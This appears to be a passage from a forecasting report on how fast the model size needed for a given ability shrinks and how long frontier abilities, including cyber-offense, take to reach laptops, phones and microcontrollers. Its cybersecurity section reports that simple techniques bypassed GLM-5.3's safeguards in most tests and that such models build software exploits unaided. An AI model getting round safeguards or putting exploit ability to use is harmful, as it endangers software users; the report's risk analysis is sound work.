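The table puts the main estimates into the same units. For estimates based on training computation, the shrink rate is the square root of the yearly fall in computation. For those based on running cost, the shrink rate assumes that cost is proportional to model size, which tends to overstate the shrinkage because many of the models are mixtures of experts.

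| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall at fixed ability | Implied shrink rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, from capability density (2023–2025) | 10.8 times | 10.8 |
| Training computation, catch-up (2023–2025) | 16 to 60 times | 4 to 7.7 |
| Training computation with post-training, Ho's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3.2 (1.4 to 7.1) |
| Training computation, tests on one scale | 6 times | 2.4 |
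| Running cost of open models, without hardware gains | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Pretraining computation only (2012–2023) | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.5) |
| Small models, newer text and recipes (2019–2025) | 1.9 times | 1.4 |

The lowest estimates leave out post-training and most distillation, both of which have made small models much better, so a long-run rate below 2 looks too low for abilities that developers care about. The density law's estimate includes gains from a burst of longer training that cannot recur at the same pace, and benchmark tuning inflates it by an unknown amount. A reasonable central estimate is that the model size needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, with a defensible range of 2 to 10. A tenfold reduction takes one year at a rate of 10, about 1.8 years at 3.5, and about 3.3 years at 2.

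The higher rates are more plausible in the first year or so after an ability appears, when the only models that have it are large and inefficient. They are also more plausible for skills such as programming and mathematics, which developers train into every new small model. For specialized biology, or for the later stages of shrinking a model to fit on a phone, a rate nearer 2 is easier to defend. Nobody has published a rate measured on a test of hazardous ability, so applying any of these rates to hazardous abilities assumes that the required model size shrinks as it does for the general skills in ordinary benchmarks.

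## How small a capable model can be, and whether it could fit a microcontroller

If the model size needed for a given ability keeps shrinking by a factor of 3.5 a year, matching Qwen3.6 27B will take 16 million parameters by early 2032. At 4 bits each, those parameters would just fill the 8 MB of memory on the ESP32-S3, the microcontroller in the earlier device table. The shrinking has to stop somewhere, as the GPT-2 example in the previous section showed, and it will probably stop much sooner for abilities that depend on many stored facts than for those that depend mainly on reasoning.

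### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold by training models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because these details were random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to record what each model had learned. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their design. With only 100 appearances, this fell to 1 bit per parameter.

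Ordinary training is less favorable, because most text contains few useful facts. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact came up 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Putting a marker, similar to a website's name, in front of the useful passages raised that to half.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models memorized at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not store more data. The 3.6-bit figure is probably higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's because it counts all memorized data, including data a model could not recall in answer to a question.

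*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, in which models achieved only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The paper does not present this as an upper limit. The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up, but all three results are within a factor of five of each other.

The ESP32-S3's 8 MB is 64 million bits, and a model stored there can't hold more information than that, however it is trained. That is room for 16 million parameters at 4 bits each, which would store 4 MB of facts at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The 2-bit figure is optimistic, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a trained model to 4 bits cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, which would leave 1.4 MB.

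One of the imaginary biographies takes roughly 56 bits, so a model of this size could hold between 200,000 and 570,000 of them if it held nothing else. That capacity might cover the main facts of a narrow subject, but it is far too little for broad knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain up to 14 billion bits, over 400 times as many as fit in 4 MB. The model also needs some of that space for grammar and reasoning.

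### Facts and reasoning

Real models show the same limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models of known size on about 1,300 questions that they cannot answer by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among models of the same size, scores rose only 0.13 points a month with newer releases, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the capability density law would predict 1.29. By contrast, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

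Li's trend implies that the model size needed for a given level of factual recall shrinks by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or about 1.8 at the top of its error range. Both rates are below the range of 2 to 10 for general ability. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the recall score much better than active parameters did, so that design does little to reduce the memory needed to store facts.

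Li's method is somewhat biased towards this result. Li sorted questions by difficulty using reference models of increasing size, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This favors questions on which size matters. Some newer models also decline to answer more often, which could hide a real improvement. However, the trend is also flat on SimpleQA, a factual test from OpenAI, although Li had scores for only 10 models.

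The extra facts that larger models learn are mostly rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and found that accuracy depends on both the number of parameters and how often a topic appears in the training text, and that larger models can recall references on more obscure topics. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separated facts a model never stored from facts it stored but could not retrieve. The share never stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

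Reasoning before answering helps models recall facts, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that it helped less capable models most. A small model that reasons well can therefore recall more of what it learned in training, but it can't recall facts it never learned.

Small models have done far better at mathematics. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presented VibeThinker-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. It scored 74.4 on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. DeepSeek R1, released less than ten months earlier and more than 400 times as large, scored 70.0. The small model had scored 4.3 before Weibo's additional training, which cost $7,800.

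Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *VibeThinker-3B*. The model has 3 billion parameters and scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME and 80.2 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On 400 olympiad-level math problems it scored 76.4, compared with 78.3 for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. Quantized to 4 bits, it takes up about 1.7 GB, which fits on most recent phones.

VibeThinker-3B is a narrow model, though. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka notes that it scored 70.2 on GPQA Diamond, where several larger models score above 80, and that Weibo did not train it to use tools or to program as an agent. The scores for competing models also come from other organizations' tests, so small differences mean little.

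Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning consists of a compact set of reusable skills, while knowledge needs room for every separate fact. The VibeThinker results and Li's flat trend both fit this hypothesis, but neither tests it directly. If it is right, a single shrink rate will not predict the order in which hazards reach small devices. Hazards that depend on a lot of specialist knowledge, as many in biology do, will need larger models for longer. Writing and analyzing code depends more on reasoning, so parts of a cyberattack could run on phones sooner. A complete attack also requires knowledge of particular software and the ability to use tools over many steps, and the VibeThinker scores measure neither.

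Li's trend describes general-purpose models, which use much of their capacity for sport, celebrities and geography. A developer could train a small model mainly on one field so that it holds far more of that field's facts than a general model of the same size. The size of general models is therefore a weaker guide to how large a specialized model would need to be.

### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to store a fact that it can look up. English Wikipedia's 4.5 billion words take up roughly 27 GB as plain text, which fits on an ordinary memory card. A program can search this text, paste the most relevant passages into the model's context and have the model answer from them. Li cites earlier work showing that this lets models answer questions about obscure facts that they get wrong from memory.

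Looking things up weakens the argument that hazardous models must be large to store enough knowledge, but doesn't refute it. The model or its user still needs some knowledge of the field to know what to search for, recognize relevant passages and notice when sources disagree. The information also has to be written down and available, and laboratory skill often isn't written down. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could search the whole internet, yet few finished the core work.

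The passages also take up context, which is a further problem for small devices. One of the microcontroller models described below can handle only 128 tokens at a time, or about 100 words, and takes around 50 milliseconds per token. Even with a longer context, it would take about eight minutes to read a 10,000-token document. A phone or laptop can use a large reference collection in practice, but today's microcontroller models can use only short excerpts from one.

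### Fewer bits and better teaching

Storing each weight in fewer than 4 bits would fit more parameters into the same memory, but the gain is limited because each weight needs at least one bit unless several weights share a bit. Going from 4 bits to 1 would at most quadruple the number of parameters. At a shrink rate of 3.5, that is a one-time gain equal to about 13 months of progress.

Whether rounding a model's weights to fewer bits lets it store more per byte depends on when the rounding happens. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models rounded to 8 bits after training kept all of their capacity, and models rounded to 4 bits kept about a third. The 4-bit models therefore stored 30% fewer facts per byte than the 8-bit ones. These models had been filled to capacity with random facts, so ordinary models may lose less.

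Developers get better results at very low precision if they round the weights during training, so that the model can adapt. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) did this and found that, for a fixed amount of memory, it is best to choose the lowest precision at which training stays stable and use the saved space for more parameters. The study measured how well models predict text, not how many facts they can recall. In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) trained a 132-million-parameter model whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1, or about 1.6 bits each. Its weights would still fill 26 MB, three times the ESP32-S3's memory.

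Distillation instead makes better use of the parameters a model has. For VibeThinker-3B, Weibo collected problems whose answers a program can check and had stronger models write several solutions to each. It discarded the wrong solutions and trained the small model on the rest. It then used reinforcement learning, concentrating on problems that the model solved about half the time. Raschka points out that Weibo did not test each stage separately, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the stronger models' solutions.

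This recipe depends on automatic checking. A program can run code or compare a number with the right answer, but it can't check whether a laboratory procedure would work. Distillation also doesn't raise the storage limit, since a student model can learn its teacher's methods but can't store all of its facts.

Another way to save memory is to run the same layers several times for each token, which adds computation without adding weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the imaginary-biography test on such models and found that looping did not increase the number of facts they could store.

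### Running weights from storage

A model can be larger than a device's memory, because a program can leave the weights on the storage drive and read them as needed, though this makes the model much slower. A fast laptop drive reads about 7 GB per second, so Qwen3.6 27B, which reads 15 GB per token, would take about two seconds per token. At that speed, the 10-million-token task from the first section would take about eight months.

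Mixture-of-experts models slow down much less. The Qwen3.6 35B A3B model reads about 1.6 GB per token, so it could generate about four tokens per second from the same drive and finish the task in under a month. Real drives are slower when the program jumps between experts, but keeping the most frequently used experts in memory recovers some of the lost speed.

In November 2026, Edge0 announced a 145-billion-parameter model that relies on this kind of arrangement. *Introducing Edge0-145B* (Edge0, 2026) claims that the model runs on a laptop with "29GB peak memory" and writes more than 80 tokens per second. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up about 73 GB. Fitting them all into 29 GB would leave 1.6 bits for each.

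Edge0's own description shows that most of the model sits outside graphics memory. The graphics processor's memory holds the most frequently used experts, the computer's main memory holds a library of about 40 GB of experts, and the drive holds another 48 GB of "vocabulary data". Together, the library and the vocabulary data total about 88 GB, or nearly 5 bits per parameter, so the 29 GB can't be the total. It probably refers to graphics memory alone. The name "vocabulary data" suggests a table with entries for each token, from which the program reads only a few at a time. If Edge0 counts that table towards the 145 billion parameters, more than half of the model may be a lookup table.

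The speed is plausible, because only about 10 billion parameters are active for each token and the program checks several guessed tokens at once. Edge0 also saves space by having each group of 64 experts share two large matrices. But the figures come from the company's own testing, and they don't show that a laptop with 32 GB of memory could run the model. According to Edge0, the machine needs at least 40 GB of main memory and a fast drive. Its claim that a 35-billion-parameter model uses about 2.5 GB on an iPhone needs the same caution, because 2.5 GB is under 0.6 bits per parameter, so the rest of the model must be in the phone's storage.

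Designs like this one loosen the memory requirement for laptops and phones. Forecasters should consider how much data the device reads for each token and where it stores that data, as well as the model's total file size.

### Language models on microcontrollers

The largest language model known to run on a cheap microcontroller uses the same idea. In the summer of 2026, the developer slvDev published this 28.9-million-parameter model for the ESP32-S3 in *esp32-ai*. According to Circuit Digest's *ESP32-S3 Runs a 28.9-Million-Parameter LLM* (2026), the chip costs about $8, and the largest earlier model on comparable hardware had about 260,000 parameters.

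The model takes up 14.9 MB, nearly twice the chip's 8 MB of main memory. It can still run because 25 million of its parameters are in a table in flash storage, and the chip reads only about 450 bytes of that table per token. The part that does most of the computing has 556,000 parameters. The model generates 9.88 tokens per second, about as fast as many people read.

The model writes simple children's stories. The esp32-ai project's *esp32-ai-tinystories* page compares its vocabulary to that of a three- or four-year-old, and it can't answer questions or follow instructions. Compared with a model that had the same core but no lookup table, the table lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 12.58 to 11.41. This is a small gain for 25 million extra parameters, which suggests that parameters in a lookup table improve a model much less than parameters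 in the core.

slvDev's second model does answer questions, though only about making espresso. The esp32-ai project's *esp32-ai-barista* has 8.9 million parameters, 1.6 million of them in the core, and produces about 14 words per second. It can use only 854 different words and punctuation marks, and it can't write a digit. Asked what grind suits a light roast, it replied that it couldn't provide a recipe. slvDev publishes no accuracy figures, because the test questions had influenced the choice of model. Another project, *ESP32 Markov Mixer, 973k parameters*, calls its own model a demonstration and not a useful assistant.

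These models are much smaller than VibeThinker-1.5B, which at 4 bits is about 90 times too large for the ESP32-S3's memory. Reading VibeThinker-3B from flash instead, at the 40 MB per second used in the earlier example, would take over 40 seconds per token. Raschka lists 36 layers for the model, each with two sets of attention keys and values, so the stored context would take about 37 KB per token and fill the chip's 8 MB after some 220 tokens. If the chip kept the context in flash as well, a 30,000-token solution to one hard problem would take nearly three weeks.

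Microcontrollers can look more capable than they are because they have run narrow vision and sound models for years. Recognizing a few spoken commands or detecting a person in a small image takes only a few hundred kilobytes. Such models could contribute to some kinds of harm, but they can't plan, explain or write code, and they are little help in forecasting when a general model will fit.

Many "AI" gadgets only send requests to a model running elsewhere. Vocolife's *ESP32 AI Agent* describes an agent on a microcontroller that keeps its tools and memory on the device while the main language model runs on another machine. A forecast should be based on the machine that runs the model. If a company owns that machine, the company can still refuse the requests.

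### The case for very low hardware needs

This evidence comes from present-day language models, which some researchers think are very wasteful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers eventually got one to run on a home computer from 1995. A typical one had 8 to 16 MB of memory and a processor of around 100 MHz. The ESP32-S3 has 8 MB and two cores at 240 MHz, so his second claim applies almost directly to microcontrollers. But he guessed that people would need between a hundred and a thousand years to get close.

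Byrnes (2023) quotes these remarks in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and defends a more moderate claim. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090, the best consumer graphics card of early 2023, could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for a few years.

Byrnes bases his argument on the brain, whose roughly 100 trillion synapses together pass on at most about 100 trillion signals per second. If each signal is equivalent to about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to what the RTX 4090 can do. Byrnes also guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of information a language model stores, and that this would compress to 10 billion bits. At that density, the whole cortex would hold about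 10 GB, which the card could read 100 times a second.

In 2024 Byrnes raised his memory estimate to as much as 100 GB after considering people who had memorized thousands of books, but he did not change his overall probabilities. The RTX 4090 has only 24 GB, so at the high end of that estimate the AI would have to keep most of its memories on slower hardware. Byrnes thinks this is tolerable because people use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

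Others object to the speed comparison. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post replied that graphics cards reach their rated speed only when multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at once. The researcher Jacob Cannell argued that compressing memories saves space but requires extra computation. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 seemed to do more thinking per operation than the brain does, but he lowered his probabilities a little.

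Byrnes also doubts the claim about the 286. That chip can address at most 16 MB, and he suspects that this is too little to store enough knowledge about a complicated world, and that the chip is too slow to work out the rest each time. The experiments on bits per parameter support the first doubt but can't settle it, because nobody knows how many facts a machine must store for a dangerous task when it can look others up.

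The strongest argument that capable models could run on modest hardware is that people have overestimated how much computation a task needs before. Byrnes quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's observation that chess once seemed to require real intelligence, yet a program much simpler than an insect's brain plays it better than any human. Similarly, few people expected a model as small as VibeThinker to do well at competition mathematics. However, chess and competition mathematics have clear rules and answers that a program can check, while most serious harm involves work that is less clearly defined and harder to check.

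For gaming cards and laptops, these arguments support the same conclusion as the measured trends and make early dates somewhat more likely. They are almost the only reason to expect a broadly capable model on a microcontroller. Neither Yudkowsky nor Byrnes describes a design that would work, so a forecast should give this possibility a small probability and no date. The smallest models with strong reasoning scores in the evidence above have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and no comparable result supports extending the shrink rate below about a billion.

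## How long frontier abilities have taken to reach consumer devices

Forecasters can look up when a model first had some ability and when a model with the same ability first fit on a given device. The time between those dates, the lag, includes the effects of better chips, better training and everything else that changed, so forecasters don't have to estimate hardware and software trends separately.

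A new ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose weights the developer does not release. Some months later an open-weight model matches it, but that model may be far too large for any home computer, so people have to wait for a smaller one. Researchers have often measured how long open-weight models take to catch up, but rarely how long the ability then takes to reach consumer devices.

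### From closed models to open weights

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date a model's weights became public with the release date of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

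Measured this way, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops, so Raschka's figure of three months applies only to the date of measurement. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Epoch AI averages the lag over time, using its index of many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and gets similar results. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026.

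The lag has not shrunk steadily towards zero. In *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, Dborin used a chart of the gap to predict that an open-weight model at the frontier would come out on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The prediction had looked close to right in late October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But the closed developers released stronger models in November.

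The choice of tests can change the measured lag by months. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can't easily train a model for questions they have never seen, so the longer figure is probably closer to the lag in practical use.

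The sources disagree about Llama 3.1 405B, for example. Raschka's data lists a lag of 71 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis scores models relative to the best result of their time on that period's tests. By its account, Llama 3.1 405B only caught up with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

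All these figures may also understate the delay because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For hazards, the relevant starting date is when the ability first appears in any model, including one that only a few partners can use.

### The lag in cybersecurity

Epoch AI found a longer lag for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best score of any open-weight model on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. Closed models had reached that score 6 to 7 months earlier. The lag differs from Raschka's three months partly because Epoch measured a different ability and partly because the leading model on its cybersecurity index is GLM-5.3 rather than Kimi, which leads on general tests.

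The most detailed measurements come from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, each needing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

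AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. A model may also stall on these tests because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall and about four months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity lag agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. The overall lag is longer than Epoch's average, so CAISI and Epoch disagree mainly about general ability.

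### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 21 of the 41 known browser flaws in a test. One other model built 2, using its developer's own supporting software, and the rest built none.

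Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held the weights back for two weeks of safety work. The defenders therefore had four to five months before anyone could download a model with a comparable kind of ability.

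In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in that contrast, but it also quotes CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

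GLM-5.3's gap to the frontier depends on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own scores. On CyberGym, which tests flaw detection, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which CAISI describes as a test of building a complete exploit from a given flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%.

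A high score on CyberGym doesn't mean that a model finds new flaws efficiently. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the paper introducing the test reports 759 crashes, and human review confirmed only 9 of them as previously unknown flaws. Long attacks are harder still. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

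Epoch's estimate also fits the view that GLM-5.3 has not caught up with Mythos Preview in all areas. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement was January or February 2026, at least six weeks before Mythos Preview. A single date for "Mythos-level ability in an open-weight model" is therefore misleading, because GLM-5.3 may have reached that level at some parts of an attack but not others.

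### The hardware these models need

Few people could run the leading open-weight models at home. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 1.7 terabytes, which would fill the usable memory of 56 RTX 5090 cards.

The size of GLM-5.3 is less certain. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, puts GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, and noze quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model with new post-training. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the released model has 320 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, 744 billion parameters take about 410 GB and 320 billion take about 180 GB. Neither fits on the best MacBook Pro, which has about 110 GB available.

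The discrepancy matters because the model's size determines whether further compression would make it fit on the laptop. At roughly 2 bits per weight, the level used to run DeepSeek V4 Flash on a laptop, 320 billion parameters would take about 91 GB and fit, while 744 billion would take about 212 GB and not fit. Even with 744 billion parameters, the model would fit at 4 bits per weight on the 512 GB desktop that Apple sold in 2025. A determined person with enough money could therefore probably run GLM-5.3 at home already, though heavy compression might remove some of the ability that makes it dangerous.

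### Gaming cards

The best measurement of the full lag from closed model to consumer device comes from a study Epoch AI published in August 2025. Epoch estimated how long open-weight models that run on a single gaming graphics card take to match the top scores of closed models. For each test, it fitted one trend line to the best closed models and another to the best models that fit on the card, then measured the average time between the lines.

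| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | people's votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch summarizes the lag as 6 to 12 months. The first three rows are not independent, since the composite index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Epoch warns that small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with that warning, because users there write their own questions, which developers can't prepare for in the same way. LM Arena votes have other weaknesses, but a year is a safer figure than six months.

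Epoch allowed models of up to 28 billion parameters while the best consumer card was the RTX 4090, with 24 GB of memory, and up to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 arrived with 32 GB. Part of the small models' improvement therefore came from the larger card. If the number of parameters needed for a given ability shrinks 3.5-fold a year, raising the limit 1.43-fold equals a little over three months of progress. Another hardware generation with a similar gain is unlikely before about 2028 because the memory market has stalled.

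The limits also assume a context of 8,000 tokens. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would raise the memory for stored context from about 6.6 to 15 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). By the same formula, the RTX 5090 could then hold about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. Newer model designs store context more compactly, and users can move part of a model into the computer's main memory, though the model then runs more slowly. The true limit could therefore be higher or lower than Epoch's.

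Epoch AI has not published an update. Its list of work through October 2026, *Open-weight models*, includes several newer results for models of any size but none for models that run on a single gaming card. At the time of the study, open-weight models of any size were about three months behind the frontier on the ECI. Subtracting that from the 6 to 12 month lag for single-card models leaves roughly 3 to 9 months for an ability to go from the best open-weight model to one that fits on a gaming card.

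### Laptops

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows the most expensive MacBook Pro from May 2024 to May 2026. For each date, its author aimed to pick the highest-scoring open-weight model that fit in 128 GB of memory and generated at least 5 tokens per second.

| Date | Model | Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
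| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

All the scores use version 4.0 of the index because Artificial Analysis changed the scale twice during the period. The quantized copies on the laptop would score slightly lower, and the heavily compressed DeepSeek model probably loses the most. The series has no closed models, so it measures how fast the best laptop model improved but does not directly measure how far that model was behind the frontier.

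The score's fall from 16 to 14 in March 2025 must be an error under the author's rule, since Qwen2.5 72B was still available. The series also leaves out QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released on March 6, 2025. Epoch's data, which use an older version of the index, score QwQ-32B at 48, Qwen2.5 32B at 26, and gpt-oss-20B, the smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120B, at 49. Reasoning training therefore explains at least part of the jump to 33 in August 2025, which the article credits to mixture-of-experts designs, and the rise had begun five months earlier.

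The article describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling every 10.7 months and extrapolates to a score of about 75 by May 2027. At that rate the score would be 102, which is above the top of the scale. A score on a bounded test can't keep doubling the way a transistor count does, so this series can't be extrapolated that way.

In August 2025, scoring 33 required gpt-oss-120B, which needs 63 GB of memory. In April 2026, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 in 15 GB. The number of parameters needed to score at least 33 therefore fell more than fourfold in eight and a half months, a rate of nearly eightfold a year, though this is only one pair of models. Qwen3.6 27B also fits on a gaming card or a 24 GB laptop. In spring 2026, it scored one point less than the best model that fit on the most expensive laptop, which had 128 GB of memory, so that laptop had almost no lead over much cheaper ones.

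### Phones

Nobody has published a similar series for phones, but Epoch's data include several models small enough to fit on a phone. The iPhone 17 Pro in the earlier device table can hold a model of about 10 billion parameters at 4 bits. The table below uses Raschka's method to compare each model of 4 to 8 billion parameters with the first closed model in Epoch's data that scored at least as high.

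| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | Lag | MMLU-Pro | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 30 | 10 months (GPT-4) | 41 | 9 months (Claude 2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 26 | 13 months (GPT-4) | 48 | 12 months (Claude 2) |
| EXAONE-Deep-7.8B | March 2025 | 62.6 | 3 months (o1) | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 61 | 8 months (o1-mini) | 74 | 12 months (GPT-4o) |
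| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 61.1 | 11 months (o1-mini) | 51.9 | 17 months (Claude 3 Opus) |

The GPQA results for 2024 mean little, because guessing alone would score 25. Epoch's data has no closed models from before June 2023, so the lags in the first two rows are also minimums. The lag for EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, from the South Korean company LG, is three months only because the model scored 0.6 points more than o1-mini did in September 2024. If it had scored slightly lower, the lag would have been six months.

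For both 2025 models with two scores, the lag is longer on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA Diamond. MMLU-Pro covers many more subjects, so it may depend more on stored facts, which small models have little room for. The DeepSeek model scored 42 on the composite index Epoch used, one point below o1-mini's score eight months earlier. Excluding the EXAONE result, phone-sized models in 2025 were roughly 8 to 17 months behind the frontier.

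A newer comparison is VibeThinker-3B, which scored 70.2 on GPQA Diamond in 2026. In Epoch's data, the first closed model to score that high was o1, in December 2024, so the lag was at least a year. A larger model that can run on a phone might have reached that score sooner.

A score measured on a server also doesn't show how slowly these models run on a phone or how much memory they need. At 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model takes up about 4.6 GB, so a phone that reads 77 GB per second could generate at most 17 tokens per second. At that speed, a 20,000-token answer would take about 20 minutes. Storing the context for that answer at 16-bit precision would take about 3 GB, which with the weights exceeds the 6 GB available. The user would have to store the context at lower precision or accept shorter reasoning.

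### Why a steady lag does not mean a steady shrink rate

It is tempting to assume that if gaming cards stay about a year behind the frontier, the required model size must be shrinking at a constant rate. But the lag also depends on how large the first model with the ability was:

> lag in years = log(size of the first model ÷ size the device can hold) ÷ log(shrink rate)

Suppose a gaming card can hold a model with 40 billion parameters, and the shrink rate is 10, meaning the number of parameters needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. An ability that first appears in a 400-billion-parameter model then reaches the card after one year, and a later ability that first appears in a 4-trillion-parameter model takes two. The shrink rate would have to rise to 100 to keep the lag at one year despite that tenfold growth in frontier models.

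Google's Gemma 2 27B has a slightly higher rating on LM Arena than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (1,286 versus 1,275). It came out a year later and is 67 times smaller, based on Epoch's figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has never published. That reduction is much faster than the 2- to 10-fold a year that the evidence on shrink rates supports. GPT-4 was probably much larger than its abilities required, so a reduction this fast is unlikely to repeat.

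New training methods can also shorten the lag without shrinking the model. On the index in Epoch's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 26 in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on the output of its reasoning model R1. The new model scored 41, close to the 43 that o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had scored. The ability reached a gaming card quickly because the method worked on models that were already small. A future ability that needs a larger model, and not just better training, would take longer.

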